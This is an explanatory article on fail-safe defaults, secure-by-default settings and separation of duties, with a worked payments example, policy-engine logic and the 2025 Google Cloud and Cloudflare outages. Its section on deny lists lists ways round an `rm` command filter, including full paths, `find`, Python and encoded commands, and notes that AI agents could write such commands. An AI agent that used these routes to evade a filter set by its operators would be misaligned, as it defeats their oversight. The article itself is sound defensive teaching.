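# Fail-safe defaults, secure-by-default configuration and separation of duties in software security

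## What do the three rules say, and where do they come from?

Fail-safe defaults, secure-by-default configuration and separation of duties are three design rules in software security that limit the harm when someone attacks a system or part of it breaks. A system with fail-safe defaults refuses every request unless a rule expressly permits it, which most engineers now call default deny. A product that is secure by default ships with the important protections switched on, so the user must act to weaken them. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no person or program can complete it alone.

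At a company that runs a payments service, default deny means that if a developer adds a function for exporting customer records and forgets to specify who may use it, nobody can use it. Secure by default means that the payments software arrives with its administration page closed to the public internet and no factory password that works on every copy. Under separation of duties, the clerk who enters a transfer of €200,000 to a new supplier cannot also release the money.

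### Principals, permissions and checks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The paper defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, a program or an AI agent, meaning a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In the payments service, the clerk and the program that sends out statements every night are both principals. A permission is one particular form of access, so permission to read an account balance is separate from permission to change it.

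An access check compares a request with the permissions of the principal that made it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its only door. The guard must know who is allowed to enter and have a reliable way to identify who is asking.

Their airline example illustrates least privilege, the rule that each principal gets only the permissions its job needs. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list, but only for the flights that agent handles. The airline may want to withhold the list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

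Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Reusing the result of an earlier check is risky because permissions can change. If the payments service stores the result of a check at nine o'clock and the clerk loses the permission at noon, the service has to update the stored result at noon too.

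Opinions differ on how far complete mediation is still practical. In a 2009 textbook that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes online, Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek describe it as the primary underpinning of a system's security. The security writer Richard Smith, in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), judged it sensible but obsolete, because the decision is now split among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make it alone. That objection applies better to network traffic than to a payments service, where one server can approve or reject every transfer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has kept the principle, under the name mediated access, as a foundation of secure design in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022).

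### The 1975 principles

Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles drawn from experience because nobody had a complete method. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and a designer can prove that it does so only by anticipating every threat. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of two users, Alice and Lucifer. The designer can find out whether Alice can read a file by asking her to try, but to establish that Lucifer cannot read it, the designer must find and block every route to the file, since Lucifer needs only one. By 1975, testers had attacked many large general-purpose systems, and every exercise had shown that users could write programs that reached information without authority.

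Much of that experience came from Multics, an early time-sharing system on which many users worked at one computer. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes how the system controlled access and the design principles behind it. One version of the paper lists seven principles, and the version published in 1974 lists five. The project's members had put these principles into words during the work rather than in advance. The first of the five is to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. A year later, Saltzer's tutorial with Schroeder extended the list to eight.

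Fail-safe defaults is the second of the eight, and Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They state it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which it allows access. In present-day terms, the designer writes an allow list, which names what the system permits, and the system refuses everything else. With a deny list, the system permits anything the list doesn't name. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred permission partly because mistakes in such a scheme tend to be noticed sooner.

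Separation of duties descends from separation of privilege, a principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. They wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that opens with a single key. Once the lock is closed, the owner can keep the keys apart and entrust each to a different person, organisation or program, so that one mishap, one successful lie or one disloyal keyholder is not enough to expose the information. This protects against an honest employee whom a caller has tricked as well as a dishonest one.

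Saltzer and Schroeder gave two examples from outside computing: the bank safe-deposit box, and the defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. Smith adds a photograph of the double-padlocked safe that held launch codes for Titan II missiles. In a computer, the keys can be any two conditions that must both be met before access is allowed. For instance, a user might want a file to change only when two people agree.

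The other six principles are economy of mechanism (a small, simple design), complete mediation, open design (security that does not depend on keeping the design secret), least privilege, least common mechanism (as little machinery as possible shared between users) and psychological acceptability (an interface that people will routinely use correctly).

Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that their eight principles serve best as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that departs from one may still be sound, but the departure is a sign of possible trouble, so the designer should review the design carefully to make sure that it deals with the problem or that the problem does not matter. The two-key principle is similarly qualified by the words "where feasible". A business with one bookkeeper cannot have a separate clerk and approver for every payment, so a low daily limit on what the bookkeeper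 can send may be sensible instead.

The US Department of Defense's computer security standard, known to practitioners as the Orange Book, included most of the principles, and they spread from there and elsewhere into textbooks. Smith reviewed twelve information security textbooks from the preceding ten years and found that few systematically set out specific principles, though almost all recognised least privilege. Smith judged that five of the eight principles still thrived in 2012, including fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege, while simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central role in practice. This is evidence that designers and teachers found the surviving rules useful, but it does not measure how many attacks the rules prevented, and neither does the 1975 paper.

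### How "default" came to mean a setting

The 1975 list has no principle called "secure by default", and it uses "default" to mean the answer to a request that no rule covers. Saltzer and Kaashoek's later list, which Saylor Academy reprints, keeps the heading "fail-safe defaults" but gives a different reason for it: "Most users won't change them, so set defaults to do something safe." Here, a default is a setting, and the reason for making it safe is based on what people do with a product after they install it.

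NIST treats default settings as a separate principle, called protective defaults, and cites Saltzer and Schroeder among its sources. Under this principle, the configuration "as shipped" puts preventing loss ahead of capability and performance, without relying on anyone to intervene. Someone then has to act deliberately to reach a configuration that does the required job with suitable protection.

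A product can have one of the two kinds of default without the other. Suppose the payments software refuses every request that no rule permits, but ships with a sample rule that lets any logged-in user view every account. It follows default deny but is not secure by default. An email product may ship with its malware filter switched on, which is a protective setting, but the filter may be a deny list that admits every attachment it does not recognise as harmful. A buyer who asks only whether a product "denies by default" may therefore be told correctly that it does and still end up with an exposed system.

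### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

The name "fail-safe defaults" can also be confusing. In safety engineering, a fail-safe device moves to its least harmful physical state when it breaks. For an electrically locked office door, that state may well be unlocked, since people inside may need to escape a fire, but someone responsible for the documents inside might want the door to stay locked.

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for people who write internet standards, records two meanings of "fail-safe" and treats them as opposing design alternatives. In the first, it is a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning that the system stays in its secure state when something fails, even if the failure damages some resource. In the second, the system protects data, property and life from damage, even if the failure lets an intruder in. Shirey advises writers not to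 use "fail-safe" without defining it.

Smith illustrates the 1975 principle with the back door of a shop. The door stays locked against people outside, and a panic lock lets people inside open it in an emergency. This satisfies both the fire officer, who needs people to be able to get out, and the owner, who needs to keep thieves from getting in, but the needs that software permissions must meet are seldom so easy to separate.

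Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that refusing access counts as a safe state only if the system's purpose is to use information. When Alice asks for an additional file and the system refuses, she keeps the access she already had, so nothing bad has happened. But when software controls a physical object, refusing a person's request may leave that object out of control.

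Massacci gives two examples. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The controllers could not reach their home server and restarted repeatedly until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before a manual reconnection behind a firewall fixed the problem. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX tried to take back control from the anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings. Nine seconds later the software forced the aircraft down. Massacci describes this as a denied override, but the comparison with default deny is loose, because no access rule blocked the pilots or the residents. The cases still show how much harm can follow when people lose control of a machine, which is enough to make a designer hesitate before applying default deny to an emergency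 stop.

Smith and Massacci also disagree about the scope of the original principle. Smith reads the 1975 phrasing as covering safety and control systems as well as access control, and treats "deny by default" as a narrower variant of it. Massacci holds that the principle was meant for information systems. The 1975 wording supports Massacci's reading, since it refers to permission and lack of access throughout, and only the name suggests anything wider.

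NIST covers both senses with a more general term, protective failure, which means that the failure of one element should neither cause an unacceptable loss nor set off another chain of loss. The designer must still decide which losses are unacceptable, which is the difficult part for a door. The more specific term default deny means that a working check refuses a request when it finds no rule permitting it. To fail closed is to refuse the action when the check breaks or gives no answer, and to fail open is to allow the action in that situation. A system can follow default deny in normal operation and still fail open when its permissions database goes offline.

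### Duties, programs and the size of a grant

Three further terms sound alike and concern different things.

| Term | What it governs | In the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | How people, roles or other principals share a sensitive task | One clerk enters a large transfer and another releases it |
| Privilege separation | How the parts of one program hold different permissions | The part that reads incoming messages cannot use the key that signs payments |
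| Least privilege | How much each principal may do | A support clerk can view a customer's recent payments and cannot change them |

The 1975 phrase "separation of privilege" adds to the confusion, because it resembles "privilege separation" but means something much closer to separation of duties. NIST renames it distributed privilege and treats it as equivalent to separation of duty. Smith also finds that writers give it several names but the same definitions and examples. The emphasis still differs, because two keys suggest two people approving one act, whereas separation of duties in business, which David Clark and David Wilson later made part of a formal security model, usually splits a task into steps. NIST's principle covers both, since several principals may have to act within the same short period, as with the missile, or in a sequence where each step enables the next, as with the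 transfer.

Least privilege alone does not provide this protection. If a manager's job includes both entering and releasing transfers, the manager can steal money alone with only the permissions the job needs. Separation of duties, in turn, does not limit each person's permissions to what the job needs. Two managers who must approve each other's transfers may each be able to read every customer's card details, so an attacker who wants those details needs to compromise only one manager.

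An example attack shows how the rules fit together. Suppose someone steals a clerk's password for the payments service. If the vendor shipped the software with a second login step switched on, and the company left it on, the attacker cannot log in with the password alone. If the attacker gets in anyway and tries the forgotten export function, default deny blocks the request because no rule gives the clerk that permission. The attacker can still do whatever the clerk may do, including entering a transfer to an invented supplier, but another principal has to release the transfer.

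Secure by default covers a system's initial configuration, default deny refuses any request that no rule covers, and separation of duties limits what one stolen account, deceived employee or faulty program can reach. Default deny and separation of duties both depend on complete mediation, which means checking every access. If an old reporting tool can write directly to the payments database, an attacker who takes over that tool can move money without a rule check or a second approver.

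## Why refuse everything that has not been expressly permitted?

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny mostly as a protection against mistakes. They expected the designers of a large system to give some objects too little thought, and default deny keeps those objects inaccessible. They also thought that listing what to refuse puts designers in the wrong frame of mind, because a conservative design needs a reason for making each object accessible.

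The two kinds of list also differ in how people discover mistakes. If an administrator of the payments service leaves refunds off a clerk's allow list, the clerk can't issue one and complains, probably the same day. If the administrator instead keeps a deny list and forgets to include "change the account that receives our takings", the gap may go unnoticed until a thief finds it, because people seldom attempt anything improper in normal use.

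Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to the code inside a system as well as to the lists that administrators see. A program can start with the answer "refuse" and change it to "allow" only when it finds a matching permission. If a bug makes the program skip part of the search, it will probably refuse a request it should have allowed, and someone will report the error.

### A worked example

Suppose the payments service offers 500 operations. The staff need 40 of them, another 60 are dangerous, and the remaining 400 are harmless but unused. A reviewer listing the operations to allow, or the ones to block, overlooks 5% of those that belong on the list.

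A reviewer who misses 5% of the operations to be listed will leave 3 of the 60 dangerous ones off a deny list, so anyone can use them. The same reviewer will leave 2 of the 40 needed ones off an allow list, so those stay blocked. The number of errors is almost the same, but clerks discover the blocked operations when they first try to use them. Once the administrator has added those two, the allow list is correct, while the deny list still has three gaps that nobody knows about.

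In the example, the reviewer's only mistakes are omissions. A reviewer could also wrongly put a dangerous operation on the allow list, and that error is as hard to notice as a gap in a deny list. The example also assumes that someone will soon try every needed operation, but a report that the accountants run once a year could stay blocked until the week they need it. The example treats needed and dangerous operations as separate groups, but releasing a transfer is both, so it has to be permitted under either list and needs some other protection, such as a second approver.

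The example also leaves out software updates, which strengthen the case for the allow list. If the next version adds 50 operations, six of them dangerous, a deny list permits all six until someone reviews them, while an allow list blocks them from the start.

Sometimes nobody can write the allow list. A public website can't name all its visitors in advance, so it has to admit strangers and block the ones who cause trouble. It can still list the few operations strangers may perform.

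### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is software that decides whether to allow each request by comparing it with written rules. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes the logic of its engine. The engine gathers every policy that applies to the request and first checks for a statement that denies it. If it finds one, it refuses the request. Otherwise, it allows the request only if a statement permits it. AWS calls a refusal based on a written rule an explicit deny, and a refusal because no rule matches an implicit deny.

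| Rules that match a clerk's request to refund a customer | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Refuse (implicit deny) |
| One that permits refunds | Allow |
| One that forbids refunds | Refuse (explicit deny) |
| One that permits refunds and one that forbids them | Refuse (explicit deny) |

The order of the policies makes no difference, as AWS's *Evaluation logic* explains. Many firewalls instead apply the first matching rule, so a broad permission placed above a narrow prohibition overrides it.

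Explicit prohibitions are useful even when the engine refuses by default, because they override broader permissions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a to-do-list application in *Cedar*, a paper on a policy language that AWS uses and has released as open source. One rule lets any user create a list, and another forbids interns to do so. When an intern tries to create a list, both rules match and the engine refuses. Without the prohibition, an administrator would have to rewrite the general rule to exclude interns and then check every later rule in case it let them back in.

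Cedar's developers have also proved that their design behaves this way. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes computer-checked proofs that a request is always refused if it matches a prohibition, that it is always refused if it matches no permission, and that every allowed request matches a permission. The proofs concern a model of the engine, and the developers test the actual program against that model on random inputs. The proofs can't establish that a customer's rules are sensible, because even a rule that lets everyone do everything is consistent with all three.

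Real engines also have exceptions. In AWS, the root user, who owns the account, has full access by default. An administrator can also set a "permissions boundary", which caps what a user's own policies can grant. But a policy attached to a resource in the same account, such as a file store, can name the user directly and grant access that the boundary does not allow. Only an explicit deny is sure to stop this. An administrator who leaves an action out of the boundary could therefore be wrong to assume that default deny will block it. Smith raises a similar concern about Windows, where a "deny" right makes it easy to revoke an inherited permission, but a mixture of permit and deny rights can be hard to interpret.

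### Deny lists over commands and text

The worked example assumed that someone could count the dangerous operations, which isn't possible for commands written as text. On Linux, the usual command for deleting files is `rm`, and an administrator might install a filter that refuses any line beginning with it. A user can still delete files by typing the program's full path, using the deletion option of the search tool `find`, running a two-line Python script, or decoding and running an encoded copy of the command. Listing 95% of the known variants doesn't remove 95% of the risk, because an attacker needs only one of the others and can invent more. The problem is the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent writes the command.

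An allow list of commands does better, but how much it restricts depends on what the listed programs can do. If it permits `find` with any options, it permits deletion, and if it permits Python, it permits nearly anything the user's account can do. The check is more reliable where the operating system carries out the action. However the user phrased the command, the operating system receives a request from a known principal to delete a particular file, and it can compare that request with a list of permissions.

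Text filters can still catch accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of systems that had only controls of this kind, and they excluded such controls from their definition of protection. They granted that a breach would probably be deliberate, but thought it a mistake to claim that such systems provided any security.

### What happens after the complaint

The argument from detection assumes that a complaint leads to the right correction. In practice the administrator has to change the rules, often under pressure, and can easily grant too much. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe Alice, a graduate student who volunteers to help with a university's 2021 applications and finds that only staff can open the folder. The administrator could write a rule for Alice and that one folder, but it is less work to let her read the applications from every year or to add her to the staff group. Any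 of these changes ends the complaint, and Alice has no reason to report the extra access.

Evidence suggests that this happens often. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators commonly worked around refusals by trial and error, which led to many security misconfigurations. In 38.1% of the cases, which came from online forums and mailing lists, the fix granted too much access. People tend to post their harder problems on forums, so the rate for everyday requests may be lower. Forum advice can also be poor. In one case involving the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to switch off access control.

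Unhelpful error messages are part of the cause. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou examined five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where the code refuses access wrote nothing to the log under default settings. The user knows about the refusal, but the administrator may have no record of which rule caused it.

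In two small experiments, better information led to far fewer insecure fixes. In the first, researchers gave 32 administrators six real access problems. With the original log messages, 27 of the administrators' fixes granted too much access, compared with one when the messages were improved. In the *Multiview* experiment, 20 participants worked on five problems, and a tool that showed possible fixes and their side effects cut the share of insecure fixes from 44% to 2%. The researchers were testing their own tools, but differences this large suggest that an organisation adopting default deny should put some effort into its refusal messages, which should name the principal, the action and the object.

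### Wildcards and excess permissions

Another way to stop complaints is to grant everything in advance with a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name. In an AWS policy, `s3:*` permits every action on Amazon's file storage service, including actions that Amazon adds later. The engine still refuses by default, but the default no longer blocks any action on that service, so it can't protect against overlooked operations.

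In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. They compared the permissions in each application's policy with those its code appeared to need. The median application had nine permissions and appeared to need one. Wildcards for actions appeared in 23.3% of the applications and wildcards for resources in 79.8%. Seven applications allowed their programs to perform any action on any resource in the account.

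Shared policies, like wildcards, gave functions permissions they did not need. One task-management application had five functions, each of which needed a single permission on a database table. The developers had written one policy with six permissions and applied it to all five, so the function for listing tasks could also delete them. Of the 789 applications, 88.6% used a single policy for all their functions.

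These figures come from public code, and many companies may manage their private systems more carefully. The measuring tool also misses some calls that go through third-party code, so the measured excess is too high. But when the researchers ran case-study applications under the trimmed policies, they found that the trimming had broken only one function.

Data from working organisations support the same conclusion. In 2021 Microsoft reported, from risk assessments at more than 150 organisations, that over 90% of identities (user accounts and programs) used less than 5% of the permissions they held. A later edition, the *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, found that only 1% of granted permissions were used. Microsoft sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as permission to restore backups, which should sit idle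 most of the time, but such permissions could hardly account for a gap this large between what is granted and what is used.

Some phone apps also declare permissions that their code never uses. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, examined 1,114 open-source Android apps and listed this as a risky practice. In a larger set of 9,875 apps, each with at least 10 million downloads, 76.44% showed at least one warning sign of taking or exposing more data than necessary. That figure includes other faults, such as sending sensitive data over the network, so it does not show how many apps held excess permissions.

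An auditor can compare an allow list with what people actually use and remove the permissions nobody uses. This isn't possible with a deny list, because nobody has written down what it permits.

### Permissions that outlive their reason

Some grants are reasonable when made but become excessive later. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) calls permissions that a principal holds but never uses "dormant permissions", and notes that they accumulate because administrators rarely trim old policies. Its proposed method leaves the old policies unchanged to avoid introducing errors, and adds a narrower layer that must also allow each request.

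An app can also gain permissions without any new decision by the user. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without asking. An app that reads text messages to pick up login codes can thus gain the power to send them. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2,244,575 apps and found that 381,026 of them, or 17%, had added a permission within a group they already used. The count is based on the permissions apps request, so it includes apps whose users had refused the whole group and were therefore unaffected. On one phone that the researchers monitored for 96 days, 13 apps expanded their permissions this way a total of 23 times.

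Withdrawing a permission can also be awkward. Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt their work. Smith warns that ignoring such changes is efficient but very risky for long-running programs that span many machines.

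Expiry dates help with both problems. Suppose a clerk's permission to issue refunds lapses after 90 days unless a manager renews it. If the manager forgets, the clerk will be refused and will report it, whereas without an expiry date the old permission would stay in place. The drawback is that expiry dates cause more refusals, which increases the temptation to grant access with a wildcard.

### Paths around the check

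Default deny has no effect on a request that never reaches the check. Android asks the user before letting an app read the phone's contacts. But an app with this permission can copy the contacts into its own store and offer them to other apps. If its developer protects the store with a custom permission at Android's default level, the phone grants that permission to any app that requests it, without asking the user. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could obtain protected data from the other this way, including text messages, locations and medical records. They confirmed with test apps that the method still works on Android 16.

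The check on the phone's own contact list worked properly in these cases, but it did not cover the copy. Similarly, if the payments service exported customer records to a shared folder every night, even strict rules on the database would not protect the exported copy. The folder would need its own allow list.

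## What should a system do when its security check fails?

Default deny doesn't cover a check that breaks. Suppose the payments service asks a permissions server whether a clerk may release a transfer and gets no reply. The program will either refuse the transfer (fail closed) or release it anyway (fail open). Programmers often make this choice without realising it, because it depends on a few lines of error handling that seldom run.

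### How a check breaks

The simplest failure is an exception, an error that stops the checking code before it reaches an answer, for instance when the code tries to read data that doesn't exist. A check can also fail because the server that holds the permissions is unreachable, or so slow that the program stops waiting (a timeout). An AI agent waiting for a person's approval can run into the same problem. The program usually can't tell a slow server from one that is down.

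The policy itself may be missing or corrupt. If a faulty update empties the rules file, the checking code can run without error and still be useless. The system then refuses everybody if the file was an allow list, or admits everybody if it was a deny list.

A check can also fail by returning an answer that looks normal but is meaningless. If a fraud filter's model never loaded, the filter might give every payment a risk score of zero, and the rest of the program will treat the zero as a real score.

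The following lines fail open by accident:

```
allowed = true
try:
    if check(clerk, "release transfer") == "deny":
        allowed = false
catch any error:
    write_to_log("permission check failed")
if allowed:
    release_transfer()
```

This code behaves correctly as long as the check works. If the check crashes, the error handler logs the failure and the program continues with `allowed` still set to true, so the money goes out. The programmer may have added the catch-all handler so that a small fault wouldn't stop the whole service. The comparison is also unsafe because it treats any reply other than "deny" as permission, including an empty reply or the word "unknown".

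A safer version starts from refusal, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, and accepts only an explicit "allow":

```
allowed = false
try:
    if check(clerk, "release transfer", wait = 2 seconds) == "allow":
        allowed = true
catch any error:
    write_to_log("permission check failed")
if allowed:
    release_transfer()
else:
    refuse_transfer()
```

The program now refuses the request if the check throws an exception, times out, cannot reach the server or gets a reply the program doesn't recognise. It still needs to log the failure, because otherwise an administrator may widen the clerk's permissions instead of repairing the server.

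*CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", is an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. It covers products designed to fall back, after an error, to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE attributes the weakness mostly to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down.

MITRE's example is a network switch, a device that sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. The switch keeps a table of which machine is on which connection. If the table overflows, the switch may start behaving like a hub, which sends every message to every connected machine. An attacker can overflow the table with false addresses and then read other people's traffic. MITRE suggests limiting the number of table entries for each connection, so that the other connections keep working normally.

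Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a more recent case in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The flaw let a user install an untrusted plugin even though its security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rated the risk low and knew of no public exploit.

In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes a list of the main security risks in web applications, gave errors of this kind their own category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category, including failing open, catching every error with one general handler, and ignoring a function's return value. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the remedy as designing systems to fail closed. But the category also includes uncaught exceptions and attempts to use missing data,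 which tend to crash a program and stop it from serving anyone, so a developer who follows the advice to fail closed can still cause a serious outage.

### Comparing the costs

The choice depends on the probability *p* that a request is an attack, given that the check has failed; the loss *L* if an attack succeeds; and the loss *C* from refusing a legitimate request. Failing closed has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The factor (1 − *p*) is included because refusing an attack does no harm, but *p* is usually small enough that *p* × *L* can simply be compared with *C*.

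Suppose 1,000 requests arrive while the check is down, a successful attack costs $50,000, and a wrongful refusal costs $2, perhaps in staff time and lost business. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, failing open lets through an average of 0.1 attacks, for an expected loss of $5,000. Refusing every request costs just under $2,000.

| Malicious requests during the failure | Expected cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed | Cheaper choice |
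|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | About $2,000 | Fail closed |
| 1 in 25,000 | $2,000 | About $2,000 | About equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 | About $2,000 | Fail open |

Few operators could say whether attacks make up 1 in 10,000 requests or 1 in 100,000 while the check is down. The break-even point is more useful, because operators then only need to judge whether the rate is above about 1 in 25,000.

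The rate on an ordinary day is a poor guide if attackers can cause the failure. If, in the last row of the table, an attacker deliberately disables the check in 5% of failures and sends one malicious request while it is down, the expected cost of failing open rises by 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, to $3,000. Failing closed is then cheaper again. With these numbers, that happens once attackers cause more than about 3% of the failures.

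If the service fails closed, an attacker can stop every payment by overloading the permissions server. The service's owner has to weigh that risk when deciding whether the service should refuse payments it can't check, and should also make the server hard to overload.

The harm from failing closed can also grow as the failure continues. A company loses little if a clerk can't release a transfer for ten minutes, but after two days it may owe its suppliers penalties. Failing open does less harm if staff can undo the action. They can hold a suspicious payment for a day and review it when the check is working again, but they can't recall a file of customer records once it has been sent. A single program may therefore need to fail open for some actions and closed for others.

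### Browsers that accept a missing answer

Web browsers have long faced this choice when they check a site's certificate, the digital document that shows the browser has reached the real site. A certificate authority issues the certificate and can revoke it early, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. Using a system called OCSP, the browser asks the authority's server whether the certificate is still valid. If the server doesn't answer, a browser with a soft-fail check connects anyway, while one with a hard-fail check blocks the site.

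Most unanswered certificate-revocation checks have innocent causes. According to agwa.name's *Google OCSP is down*, certificate authorities had a poor record of keeping their OCSP servers running, and firewalls often interfered with the queries. Edge, Safari and Firefox all used soft-fail at the time of that post because they would otherwise have constantly rejected good connections. For this reason, according to the post, the failure of Google's own OCSP server probably did very little harm. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reported that browser makers also used soft-fail because they feared losing users to a less strict competitor.

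However, soft-fail does little against the attack that revocation is meant to stop. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can normally block the OCSP query too. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, made this argument on the blog ImperialViolet (2012), where he compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A successful check also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it revealed something to the certificate authority about which sites a person was visiting. Google turned the checks off in Chrome.

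An attacker can make a browser's certificate revocation check fail, which is a reason to fail closed and refuse the connection. But refusing can also do a lot of harm, because an unreliable OCSP server, which tells browsers whether certificates have been revoked, could make thousands of honest sites unreachable. Neither choice is good while the check depends on a server that often fails to answer. A browser maker can avoid much of the problem by sending browsers lists of revoked certificates in advance, so that the check no longer needs a live reply.

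Even hard-fail would miss some attacks. In a later post, ImperialViolet (2014) considers an attacker who persuades a domain registrar to redirect a site's traffic. A site can send a recent OCSP answer along with its certificate, so the attacker can send a favourable answer saved from before the revocation. A browser that required an answer would accept this one because its signature is genuine and it has not expired. Such answers stay valid for days, and people usually notice and correct a redirection sooner than that.

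### Three outages in 2025

On 12 June 2025 a failure in Google Cloud showed how harmful it can be to refuse requests when a check fails. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose checkout and payments were disrupted by the outage, reproduces Google's incident report. Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which helps check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit.

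On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the check region by region, but the faulty code never ran during the release because no policy yet triggered it. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The blank fields crashed the new code, and Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region.

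Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had an off switch for the new check and finished applying it within 40 minutes, but one large region, us-central-1, took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. As the copies of Service Control restarted there, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying. Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because the outage had also taken down Google's system for reporting outages.

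Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that it could keep serving requests when one check failed. Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because an hour without limits would mostly use up some of Google's capacity. It would be dangerous for authorisation, because a stranger could then read a customer's files. Google did not specify which checks would fail open, but separating them at least makes it possible to decide this for each check.

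Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had two similar outages later in the year. The first began at 11:20 UTC on 18 November. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced it to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates enlarged a file used to recognise bots (automated visitors). The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, but the new version exceeded the software's limit of 200. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

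Different parts of Cloudflare's network failed in different ways on the same day:

| Part of the network | How it failed | What people experienced |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the traffic-handling software | It crashed on the oversized file | Error pages instead of websites |
| Old version of the same software | It gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots turned away real visitors |
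| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | It could not confirm new logins | Most new logins failed, but people already logged in could continue |
| Email security | It lost one source of information about senders | Email still arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

Access failed closed, as a login system should. Prince reported that nobody whose login failed had reached the application behind it. A failed bot check was a much weaker reason to stop traffic, since a site is usually better off going without bot scores for an hour than being unreachable.

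Cloudflare's engineers also struggled to tell whether they were under attack, and at first suspected a very large one. The network recovered and failed again as good and bad versions of the file went out at five-minute intervals, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. An operator who plans to choose between failing open and failing closed during an incident may therefore have to guess the most important number in the cost rule.

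The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers were strengthening the company's web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests, against a newly disclosed flaw in the React software. They switched off an internal testing tool that got in the way, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. This exposed a bug that existed only in the old version of the traffic-handling software, which looked for a result that the disabled tool had never produced.

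Failing open would have been harder to justify that day. The affected customers were those who used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules, and attackers were looking for sites with the React flaw. If the firewall had let all traffic through, both visitors and the attacks it was meant to stop would have reached the sites.

At both companies, traffic stopped because a program that handled every request crashed, which had the same effect as refusing the requests. Nobody had weighed the costs and decided that these particular errors should stop traffic. Cloudflare later described its error handling as "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and began replacing it. It also said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

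### Keeping the last policy that worked

A system often has a better option than refusing or allowing everything. If it can't read a new policy, it can keep using the previous one. Cloudflare concluded in its December plan, *Code Orange* (2025), that tested default values would have kept traffic moving in November, with a temporary loss of accuracy in detecting bots at worst. According to a follow-up, also titled *Code Orange*, its systems now use the last good configuration where they can, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where they have none, each system fails open or closed according to a decision made for that case.

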